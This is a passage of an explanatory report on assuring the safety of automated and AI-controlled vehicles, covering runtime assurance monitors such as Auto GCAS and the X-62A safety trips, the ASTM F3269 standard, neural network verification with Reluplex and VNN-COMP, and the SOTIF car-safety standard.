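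The parameter γ determines how early the filter acts. At a steady 20 m/s with γ = 1, the filter starts braking when the gap falls below 60 metres. With γ = 2, it starts at 50 metres and has to brake more sharply.

All of this depends on the value of b. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². Its stopping distance at 20 m/s is then about 67 metres. If the gap is 50 metres, the car will hit the lorry at 10 m/s (36 km/h) even with full braking. A filter still set to b = 5 calculates that the car has 10 metres to spare. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the car can achieve on this road.

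Engineers could design for the wet road and set b to 3. The filter would then begin to brake at about 87 metres instead of 60, even on dry roads, where the extra caution is unnecessary. People are likely to switch off a safeguard that annoys them, and the designers of the F-16's ground collision system had to take this seriously.

### The ground collision system on the F-16

Accidents in which the pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Pilots black out in tight turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

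The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to come within a set margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Auto GCAS is a form of Simplex in which the pilot is the untrusted controller.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor was shouting "two recover" over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

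The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably cause pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated their timing and anxiety. The designers concluded from these flights that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it would still work. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller margins for low flying, or switch the system off.

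In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it also saved three F-22s. DefenceTalk reported a forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the American fleet, and it has already saved more people than that.

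These counts don't come from a controlled experiment, and some disoriented pilots might have recovered without help. But the saves of unconscious pilots are hard to doubt. Customers seem convinced. Israel has ordered the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that two more types of aircraft will get it.

Auto GCAS is weaker evidence about AI. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning. Its record shows that a monitor and a simple backup can work for years in service with very few unwanted interventions, but not how well they would work with a neural network, which may fail more often than a trained pilot and in stranger ways.

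### A neural network on the runway

Boeing built an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and other software uses the estimate to steer. Networks for this job can be large. One described in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

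In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tried to improve the network itself. They used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the centreline, then retrained the network on what they found. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure but could not rule out others that the search missed.

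As part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace assumed that the network would sometimes fail and built a runtime assurance system around it. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that the normal process did not suit the network because DO-178C requires evidence that software does nothing beyond its requirements. Engineers supply this evidence partly by tracing code back to the requirements, which nobody can do for a network's parameters.

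The Collins system has three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without the network. One uses GPS, another finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector picks the monitor with the smallest likely error. If the aircraft seems about to leave the safe part of the runway, another component commands it to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The team generated the selector and the component that issues these commands automatically from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

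To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network poorly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, when the shadows are different. They trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In the runs that Cofer presents, the monitors detected the problem and the system kept the aircraft safe. He gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how reliably.

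Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. On a runway they can, because GPS gives an independent measurement of the aircraft's position. The aircraft may still need the network because the monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is close to leaving the runway, which is easier than keeping it on the centreline in all conditions. For other tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, there may be no simple check, and a monitor good enough to catch the network's mistakes could be as hard to verify as the network.

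The engineers later tested a similar design in flight. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites their 2022 report on flight-testing a neural network for avoiding other aircraft.

### AI agents in a modified fighter

The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A, a two-seat F-16, to test experimental flight controls. The aircraft's safeguard, which dates from the 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. According to the trade publication The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

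Agents trained by machine learning began to fly the aircraft in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023. By the end, the agents were dogfighting with a crewed F-16 and the team had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every flight had been low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

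DARPA said that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). But 21 flights without a violation only rule out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate above about one flight in seven. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same system. The flights are better evidence that the safeguard is useful for research. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says that teams could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours.

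The tests have since become more ambitious. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown manoeuvres for evading missiles, according to Army Recognition. In August the company said that another agent had intercepted a live aircraft 27 times in eight flights, using data from an onboard infrared sensor instead of simulated targets. The August announcement, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), does not say how often a safety trip or a pilot had to take over, which would be more useful than the number of intercepts for judging the agent's safety. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force and DARPA are also testing other F-16s with equipment for AI control, under human supervision.

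A safety filter has flown on the X-62A as well. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one that blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. The weight λ is close to zero when the aircraft is well inside its safe set and rises to one at the edge, so the backup takes over from the pilot gradually. The team flew 14 tests in five flights, with a human pilot who tried to breach a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet, a boundary around forbidden airspace and a limit of 4 g. They believe these were the first flights to use control barrier functions on a full-sized aeroplane.

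The filter enforced the altitude limits and kept the aircraft out of the forbidden airspace. The aircraft exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. The engineers could have damped this motion by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to. Singletary runs a company that sells such safety technology, so an independent replication would be useful, but the team reports these problems openly.

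In these tests the filter supervised a human, while the AI agents flew with the older safety trips. An earlier paper from the same group, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a filter to supervise a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### From research to a standard

ASTM International, an industry standards body, published the runtime assurance standard F3269 in 2017. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the standard's ideas from Simplex through two Air Force studies in 2013 and 2015, which supplied mathematics for setting the boundaries and a first argument for certification. Nagarajan's co-authors include engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, so people who might have to approve such systems helped explain the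 standard.

F3269 calls the untrusted controller the "complex function" and surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. An additional component checks incoming data before the monitor uses it. Two rules do most of the work:

- The trusted components need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If its job is safety-critical enough for level A, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A.
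- For every condition in which the complex function operates, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation in that condition.

The first rule shifts the most demanding certification work to a smaller piece of software. At DO-178B-era productivity, a controller of 100,000 lines takes 38 to 152 person-years at level A. If the monitor and recovery function came to 5,000 lines, they would take 2 to 8 person-years at level A. The controller would take another 7 to 18 at level D, if the authority accepted that level, for a total of 9 to 26 person-years. Real projects would also need additional effort for the proofs and the safety analysis.

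The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "unmanned" from its title and may apply to some crewed aircraft. Its worked examples include a ground collision avoidance system and an autopilot based on machine learning. It also lets manufacturers use car parts or commercial software that could never meet DO-178C, and lets them upgrade the complex function after certification with little further approval.

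ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design and expects it to provide a way to accept functions that have been hard to certify. Its standard has no legal force of its own, so an applicant has to agree with the aviation authority on what the system covers and what evidence is sufficient. In 2020 Cofer said that a goal was for the FAA to let companies update a monitored function without recertifying the aircraft.

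NASA's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) makes recommendations meant to inform the FAA's rules. It states that runtime assurance does not remove the obligation to assure the system it monitors. If the FAA takes this view, a manufacturer may get credit for the monitor but still have to produce substantial evidence about the network. The earlier NASA-funded study of air taxis gave a more optimistic view of reducing that burden.

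Small drones may have an easier route to approval. In one category of European drone operations, the requirements depend on the risk of the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could enforce limits on altitude, speed and area, which would reduce the risk that the operator has to account for. This would make the monitor clearly useful even if little is known about the autopilot.

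### Limits

Recoverable sets are hard to compute for complicated vehicles. The exact method solves an equation over all possible states. With 100 values for each variable, the car's speed and distance give 10,000 combinations, but the eight variables in Singletary's simplified aircraft model give 10¹⁶. Engineers can use a smaller set that is easier to describe, but the backup will then take over more often than necessary. They can also simulate the recovery manoeuvre during flight, as Auto GCAS does, and check only the current state. This requires an accurate forecast, and errors grow as the manoeuvre gets longer.

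The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the vehicle's position. If a sensor on the car in the braking example overstates the gap by 10 metres, the filter requires no braking at a true distance of 50 metres, and only half braking at 40 metres, where full braking is needed. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor keep working in conditions that disable the untrusted function. Fog that causes errors in a neural network could also cause them in a conventional image-processing program, so the GPS and inertial monitors on the Collins system add more protection than a second camera would.

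A backup controller also needs a safe state that it can bring the vehicle to. A car can usually stop and a helicopter can land, but an aeroplane has to keep moving and can circle only until it runs out of fuel. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a runway in use or in the fast lane of a motorway. The X-62A avoids the problem by handing over to an experienced test pilot, but an aircraft without a pilot can't do this.

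Sometimes two safeguards require conflicting manoeuvres, as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design from NASA's research that deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may enter the forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. A system that considers both dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

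A monitor that can override a controller can also cause an accident by itself. Auto GCAS must not pull up while the aircraft is connected to a tanker, and a faulty navigation sensor must not make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The system therefore checks its own sensors and does not act if a subsystem it needs has failed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examined both a neural network and its runtime assurance safeguard for hazards ahead of a planned flight test. The test plan kept a human pilot ready to take over and left enough space between the aircraft to recover if the safeguard failed. The 737 MAX crashes show the danger of an automatic override that relies on one sensor, although MCAS was not a runtime assurance system.

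## Proving properties of control software and neural networks

Runtime assurance needs a monitor and a backup that work every time, and it helps little with tasks for which nobody can build a simple monitor. Engineers can try to address both problems by proving that the software does what it should. Formal verification shows that a stated property holds for every input in a defined range, whereas a test covers only one set of inputs. Aircraft makers have used proofs on ordinary flight software for more than twenty years. Neural networks are much harder to verify, and the first proofs about networks of a practical size came in 2017.

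### Replacing tests with proofs

Suppose a function in a flight control program has to limit the rudder command c, a whole number of degrees, to 25 degrees in either direction. It has two lines:

1. If c is greater than 25, set c to 25.
2. If c is less than −25, set c to −25.

Engineers prove that c always ends up between −25 and 25 by working backwards from that result. Line 2 corrects any value below −25, so c ends up in range as long as it is no more than 25 when line 2 begins. Line 1 ensures this for any starting value. The proof therefore covers every starting value c can hold, which is more than four billion if c has 32 bits, while a tester might try half a dozen.

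Airbus has used this technique, which it calls unit proof, since 2002. According to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, its engineers write the requirements for each function in a formal language while they design the program. A tool called Caveat then works out what must be true for the code to meet those requirements, and an engineer usually has to help it finish the proof. Caveat examines one function at a time and uses stand-ins for any functions that function calls. It can therefore miss mistakes caused by one programmer misunderstanding what another's function does.

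Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus used the proof tool Caveat on the A380 in place of unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately. But DO-178B, the standard at the time, recognised only reviews, analyses and tests, and other companies found it hard to get certification credit for proofs. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) includes the complaint that there were "no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project".

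The standards bodies responded with DO-333, the *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (RTCA, 2011). It adds to, modifies or replaces objectives in the main standard for companies that use formal methods, so a proof can count where DO-178C would otherwise require a test. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who described the drafting, worked for Airbus, NASA, the French aerospace laboratory Onera and a maker of engine controls, and two of them had also helped write the account of Airbus's proofs. NASA expected companies to need more guidance than the supplement gave them, so it then paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to work through the examples in NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

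A proof about source code may not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft, because the compiler can introduce errors when it translates the code. Unit tests run the compiled program, so they also check the compiler's work. A company that replaces them with proofs has to show in some other way that the proved properties still hold after compilation. It can trace each piece of source code to the corresponding machine code, or use a compiler that has been proved correct.

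Airbus also uses tools that analyse the machine code directly. One calculates an upper limit on how long each task can take, and another calculates the most memory it can need. When Souyris and colleagues wrote, the company was preparing to add a third tool, Astrée, which looks for errors such as division by zero. Astrée follows ranges of values through a program instead of single values. If the ranges are too wide, it reports errors that cannot happen, which engineers waste time investigating. After its developers adapted it to the kind of control program Airbus writes, it could analyse 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms.

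Airbus's engineers call verification the heaviest task in developing flight software, so reducing that work could save a lot of money. It is less clear how much Airbus has saved by using proofs.

### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested verified software against people trying to break it. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The helicopter's mission computer ran seL4, an operating system core that isolates a computer's other programs from one another. A team in Australia had already put about 20 person-years into proving that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code meet their specification.

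Before the researchers rebuilt the helicopter's software, attackers had been able to take over the aircraft without much trouble. In 2015, a team of professional hackers had six weeks to attack the rebuilt version. They started with far more access than a real attacker could expect, including control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could disrupt that part, but could not use it to reach anything that affected the flight.

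Most of the programs on the helicopter had no proof. The researchers had concentrated on the small piece that everything else depended on, as is done in runtime assurance. The seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked as its manual describes, and it did not cover attacks that jam the radio or imitate GPS signals. The proved properties also concerned only security, so a badly designed flight controller could still have crashed the helicopter without violating them.

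### A collision-avoidance table that was too big

Engineers can specify what a rudder limiter or an operating system should do, and the program's structure helps them prove that the program meets the specification. A neural network consists of thousands of numbers set by training and lacks the structure that helps with such proofs. Researchers had to deal with this problem in ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

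The system was designed around a large table that gives the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about fitting it into certified avionics. Engineers trained neural networks to imitate the table and eventually settled on 45 of them, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach similar heights.

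Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both. The network passes these through 300 neurons in six layers and produces a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this was not enough to certify the networks. They also produce an output for every point between the ones tested, and any of those outputs could be wrong. Certification would require a proof that the networks never produce certain bad advice.

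### How Reluplex works

Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds the results to get a number z. If z is positive, the neuron outputs z, and otherwise it outputs zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write it as max(0, z).

The following network has two such neurons, p and q:

p = max(0, x)

q = max(0, −x)

y = p + q

Suppose engineers want to prove that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. They negate the property and look for an x in that range for which y is at least 1.5. Any such x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is true.

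Computers can solve large systems of linear constraints efficiently with the simplex method, which dates from the 1940s. Everything in this example is linear except the two ReLUs, and each of those is linear once it is clear whether the neuron is active (z is zero or more, and the neuron passes it on) or inactive (z is zero or less, and the neuron passes on zero). The solver can therefore split the problem into cases:

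| p | q | What follows | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 and y = x | 1 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and y = −x | 1 |
| active | active | x = 0 and y = 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 and y = 0 | 0 |

In no case does y reach 1.5, so the property holds.

Two neurons give four cases, but 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Their method delays splitting into cases for as long as possible.

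To see how, suppose the engineers want to prove that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for a case where y is at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and repairs whatever is wrong:

1. y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. y must equal p + q, so it raises p to 0.5.
3. p must equal max(0, x), so it raises x to 0.5.
4. q must equal max(0, −0.5), which is zero. It already is.

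All the constraints are now satisfied, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without splitting into cases. In a larger network, one repair often undoes another, so the program splits a neuron into its two cases once it has repaired that neuron five times.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took a minute and a half. The best of the others solved three, although each solver had four hours per question.

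### One property in numbers

The researchers then tested ten properties that mattered for collision avoidance. The third concerns another aircraft that is straight ahead and coming closer. In numbers, the conditions are:

- The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- It lies within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, or about 178 degrees.
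- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

In all such encounters, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved that this holds for 42 networks in 28,156 seconds (just under eight hours). The researchers left out three networks, which cover cases where the aircraft would not be at similar heights for at least a minute and there was no previous advice to turn.

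Other properties took longer. For the first property, which covers distant and slow aircraft, Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove 41 cases and ran out of time on four more. It also found a counterexample to the eighth property, where a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

### Fewer cases through better bounds

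Later tools became much faster by working out what range of values each neuron can take. In the two-neuron network, if x is between −1 and 1, p and q are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. Astrée applies the same idea to ordinary programs, and it has the same drawback there. The range is too wide to prove that y stays below 1.5, because it allows p and q to be 1 at the same time, which cannot happen.

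Deciding whether one neuron is active then also settles the other, so the proof needs two cases instead of four. If x is between 0 and 1, the input to q is never positive, so q is zero and y is at most 1. The same reasoning covers negative x. Katz and colleagues often saw this in the ACAS Xu networks, where splitting about a tenth of the neurons determined whether each of the rest was active.

A better bound avoids splitting altogether. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is no more than (z + 1)/2, a straight line that touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. Adding the bounds for p and q gives:

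y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, which proves the property. The best current tools calculate such bounds for many cases in parallel on graphics processors, and split a neuron only if the bounds are too loose.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a much faster result for the third ACAS Xu property. The French tool PyRAT proved it for the same 42 networks in about 50 seconds altogether. Some of the improvement comes from better hardware.

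### What the tools can verify in 2026

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, has run every year since 2020. In 2026 eleven teams entered, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Solving a problem means proving the property or finding a counterexample within the time limit, which was under two minutes for the ACAS Xu problems.

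| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate responds sensibly to changed sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same if pixels change slightly | 123 of 200 |
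| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label stays the same if pixels change slightly | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | Label stays the same if one or more pixels change | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its operations and the range of inputs, as well as its size. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet-16, but they contain operations harder to bound than a ReLU. When the inputs are limited to tiny changes to an image, most neurons stay either active or inactive throughout, so the solver has few cases to consider.

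The 94% figure gives too favourable an impression of the field. Almost a third of the problems concern text classifiers with only 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved all of these. Without them, its share falls to 91%. Entrants also vote on which sets to include in the main track. One of the harder sets consists of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and the winner solved 38 of its 60 problems. This training makes the networks less accurate. One labels 84% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for only 66%.

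Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a counterexample. The winner had one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Rounding can cause errors even when the method is sound, and Katz and colleagues warned that it kept Reluplex from guaranteeing correct results. Only some problem sets have known answers to catch mistakes. On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The set's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a wrongly reported proof would probably go undetected.

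An aviation authority would need more assurance than this before accepting a verifier's result in place of tests. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. That program would be much easier to trust than the verifier, for the same reason that engineers trust a simple monitor over a complex controller.

Certification gave the field its first important example, but most of its problems now come from other areas, including databases, power grids and malware detection. The set of problems on aircraft parts came from Collins Aerospace, which wanted verification researchers to work on realistic aviation examples. The 2026 report acknowledges research grants from the US Air Force, DARPA, the NSF and the German Research Foundation, and two software companies paid for the computing.

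### From the network to the aircraft

All the ACAS Xu properties describe the network's output at a single moment. Whether a collision occurs also depends on what happens afterwards, as the aircraft turns, the distances change and the system issues new advisories.

The proof of the third property rules out one obviously bad answer from the network, but it does not show that the drone avoids a collision, a question Katz and colleagues left for later work. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn at three degrees per second would move the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. If the aircraft were at the same height, even correct advice would come too late to make much difference.

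To answer it, a verifier has to analyse the network together with a model of the aircraft. It can start with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculate all the advice the network could give, and use the model to find everywhere the aircraft could be a moment later. It then repeats the calculation from this new set. Each set has to include every real possibility, so in practice it is somewhat too large, and the excess accumulates. If each step made the set 5% wider than necessary, after 60 steps it would be almost 19 times as wide as necessary. The verifier might then report that a collision is possible when it could never happen. Researchers hold a separate competition for such problems, with four tools and 12 problems in 2026.

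Another way is to find a function like the h in a safety filter, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and to prove that the controller never lets it fall below zero. Such a proof covers any length of time. The function can be a neural network, and the verification competition includes 12 problems of this kind. Three tools solved them all, proving half of the properties and finding counterexamples to the others. But the systems are simple, with two to six state variables. Engineers have to cover the whole range of each variable, so the problem quickly becomes harder as they add variables.

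### The property and the model of the world

A complete system can be unsafe even if a proof about it is correct, because people have to choose what to prove and how to describe the world. Software can satisfy all its requirements and still contribute to an accident, as the A320's did at Warsaw.

It is easy to choose the wrong property to verify. The second ACAS Xu property, for example, was stricter than what the engineers wanted. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers investigated and judged the networks' behavior acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

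Images are harder because nobody knows how to write "this picture contains a pedestrian" as a set of inequalities about pixels. Researchers usually prove something they can write down instead, such as that a label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than one part in 255. This protects against some deliberate attacks and some noise, but offers little assurance about fog or a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The proof can also hold for a label that was wrong to begin with. In one problem set about indoor robots, the winner solved 99 of 100 problems, but the camera movements in those problems are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

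The model of the world can be wrong too. One set of problems in the competition concerns a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A verifier cannot consider every possible picture of a runway, so the researchers replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent everything else about the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. Their proofs apply only to pictures the generator can produce, and a real runway might have a shadow or a patch of new tarmac that the generator cannot reproduce. In another set, which concerns the stability of a small drone, a neural network trained to imitate the drone replaces the equations of flight.

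Runtime assurance has the same weakness, as the car on the wet road showed, but unlike a proof completed before the vehicle leaves the factory, it can use measurements made during the journey to detect problems. Engineers can combine the two by having a monitor check the proof's assumptions, such as tyre grip, and switch to a backup when they no longer hold.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the effort that proving takes. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write a tool called Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track and gave no wrong answers there. The winner, which builds on many years of research, solved 56 more. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes software that lets AI agents choose and run more than 60 existing verifiers, a task that previously took expert knowledge.

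AI models are well suited to writing proofs because a computer can check the result. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, lists "makes stuff up" as the weakness of AI agents, but a proof checker rejects invented steps. Work like that on seL4, which took 20 person-years, could become affordable for ordinary control software, and companies might then prove properties they now only test.

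Neural networks still need specialised solvers. Even small modern networks have tens of millions of parameters, and Daggitt (2026) points out that merely writing down a network can crash a proof assistant such as Lean, the kind of program that checks most AI-written proofs. An AI agent can write a better solver, as Vibecheck demonstrates, but writing proofs faster does not avoid the worst-case growth in the number of cases to check.

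Vojdani says the main weakness of formal verification is the high cost of modelling, which means describing the program, its surroundings and the desired behaviour in mathematical terms. AI can also draft these descriptions, and may include conditions that engineers forgot. But a proof checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong property, and it cannot check whether the model matches a real runway. Someone who understands the aircraft still has to check that the property is the one they want, and test flights have to show whether the model is accurate.

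Faster proofs help engineers find some of the mistakes in the properties they write. When a proof attempt takes seconds instead of days, they can try many versions of a property and examine each counterexample, which is how the ACAS Xu researchers learned that their second property was too strict. This works less well when a property is too weak, because the proof succeeds and produces no counterexample.

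## Car safety when nothing has broken

A proof covers only the properties that engineers specified, and they keep meeting situations on public roads that they did not anticipate. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), gives carmakers a method for finding such situations before someone gets hurt. Carmakers that follow it must judge the risk from scenarios they have not yet discovered, and this requirement has created much of the demand for research on testing automated cars.

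### How SOTIF works

A car that brakes by itself when its camera detects a pedestrian can fail to brake even when every chip and line of code works as designed. For example, if the car turns towards a low sun, glare can wash out part of the camera's picture, and the software may not recognise a woman crossing the street.

ISO calls the camera's weakness a functional insufficiency. Here the insufficiency is in performance, because the camera cannot cope with so much light. It would be in the specification if the camera saw the woman but the engineers had only required the car to stop for people on marked crossings. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

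A driver who has stopped watching the road because the system usually works can no longer correct the camera's mistake, though the inattention did not cause it. ISO counts this inattention as foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer has to plan for it.

The standard sorts all the scenarios a car might meet into four areas. The examples in the bottom row stop being unknown once somebody thinks of them.

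| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Pedestrian crossing with the sun behind the car | Pedestrian crossing with low sun ahead |
| **Unknown** | An odd reflection that the software happens to handle | Glare from a glass building that hides a cyclist |

Engineers begin with the known hazards. They review the sensors, the algorithms and users' likely mistakes, and list conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. They also set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which they may derive from traffic statistics. Then they test the conditions they listed. For low sun, they might drive a car towards a dummy on a test track at different times of day and record the sun angles at which the camera misses it.

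If the risk from low sun is too high, engineers can improve the system, restrict its use or hand control to the driver. One improvement is to add lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, or radar, which uses radio waves, because low sun affects both much less than it affects a camera. Waymo's latest robotaxis have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to company figures in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. A cheaper car might instead switch the function off when the sun could interfere with the camera. Once a remedy works, the low-sun scenario is known and no longer hazardous. But remedies can create new hazards, such as a car braking for a road sign mistaken for a vehicle, so the engineers have to repeat the analysis.

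To find unknown hazards, companies drive long distances on varied roads and run simulations with random variations. Each surprise becomes a known scenario that they can fix. Deciding when to stop is hard, but a statistical rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough guide. The chance that the next event will be of a new type is about equal to the share of events so far whose type has occurred only once. If a test fleet has recorded 200 dangerous surprises and 10 of them were of types seen only once, the next surprise has about a 5% chance of being a new type. The estimate holds only for the roads and weather in which the fleet drove, and it does not measure how dangerous the new surprises will be.

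The 2022 edition therefore added a chapter on monitoring cars after their sale. Waymo's recent problems show why. Claims Journal reports that the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Both situations are easy to name in advance, so the unknown part was presumably some detail of how they looked or developed.

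### Searching for rare scenarios

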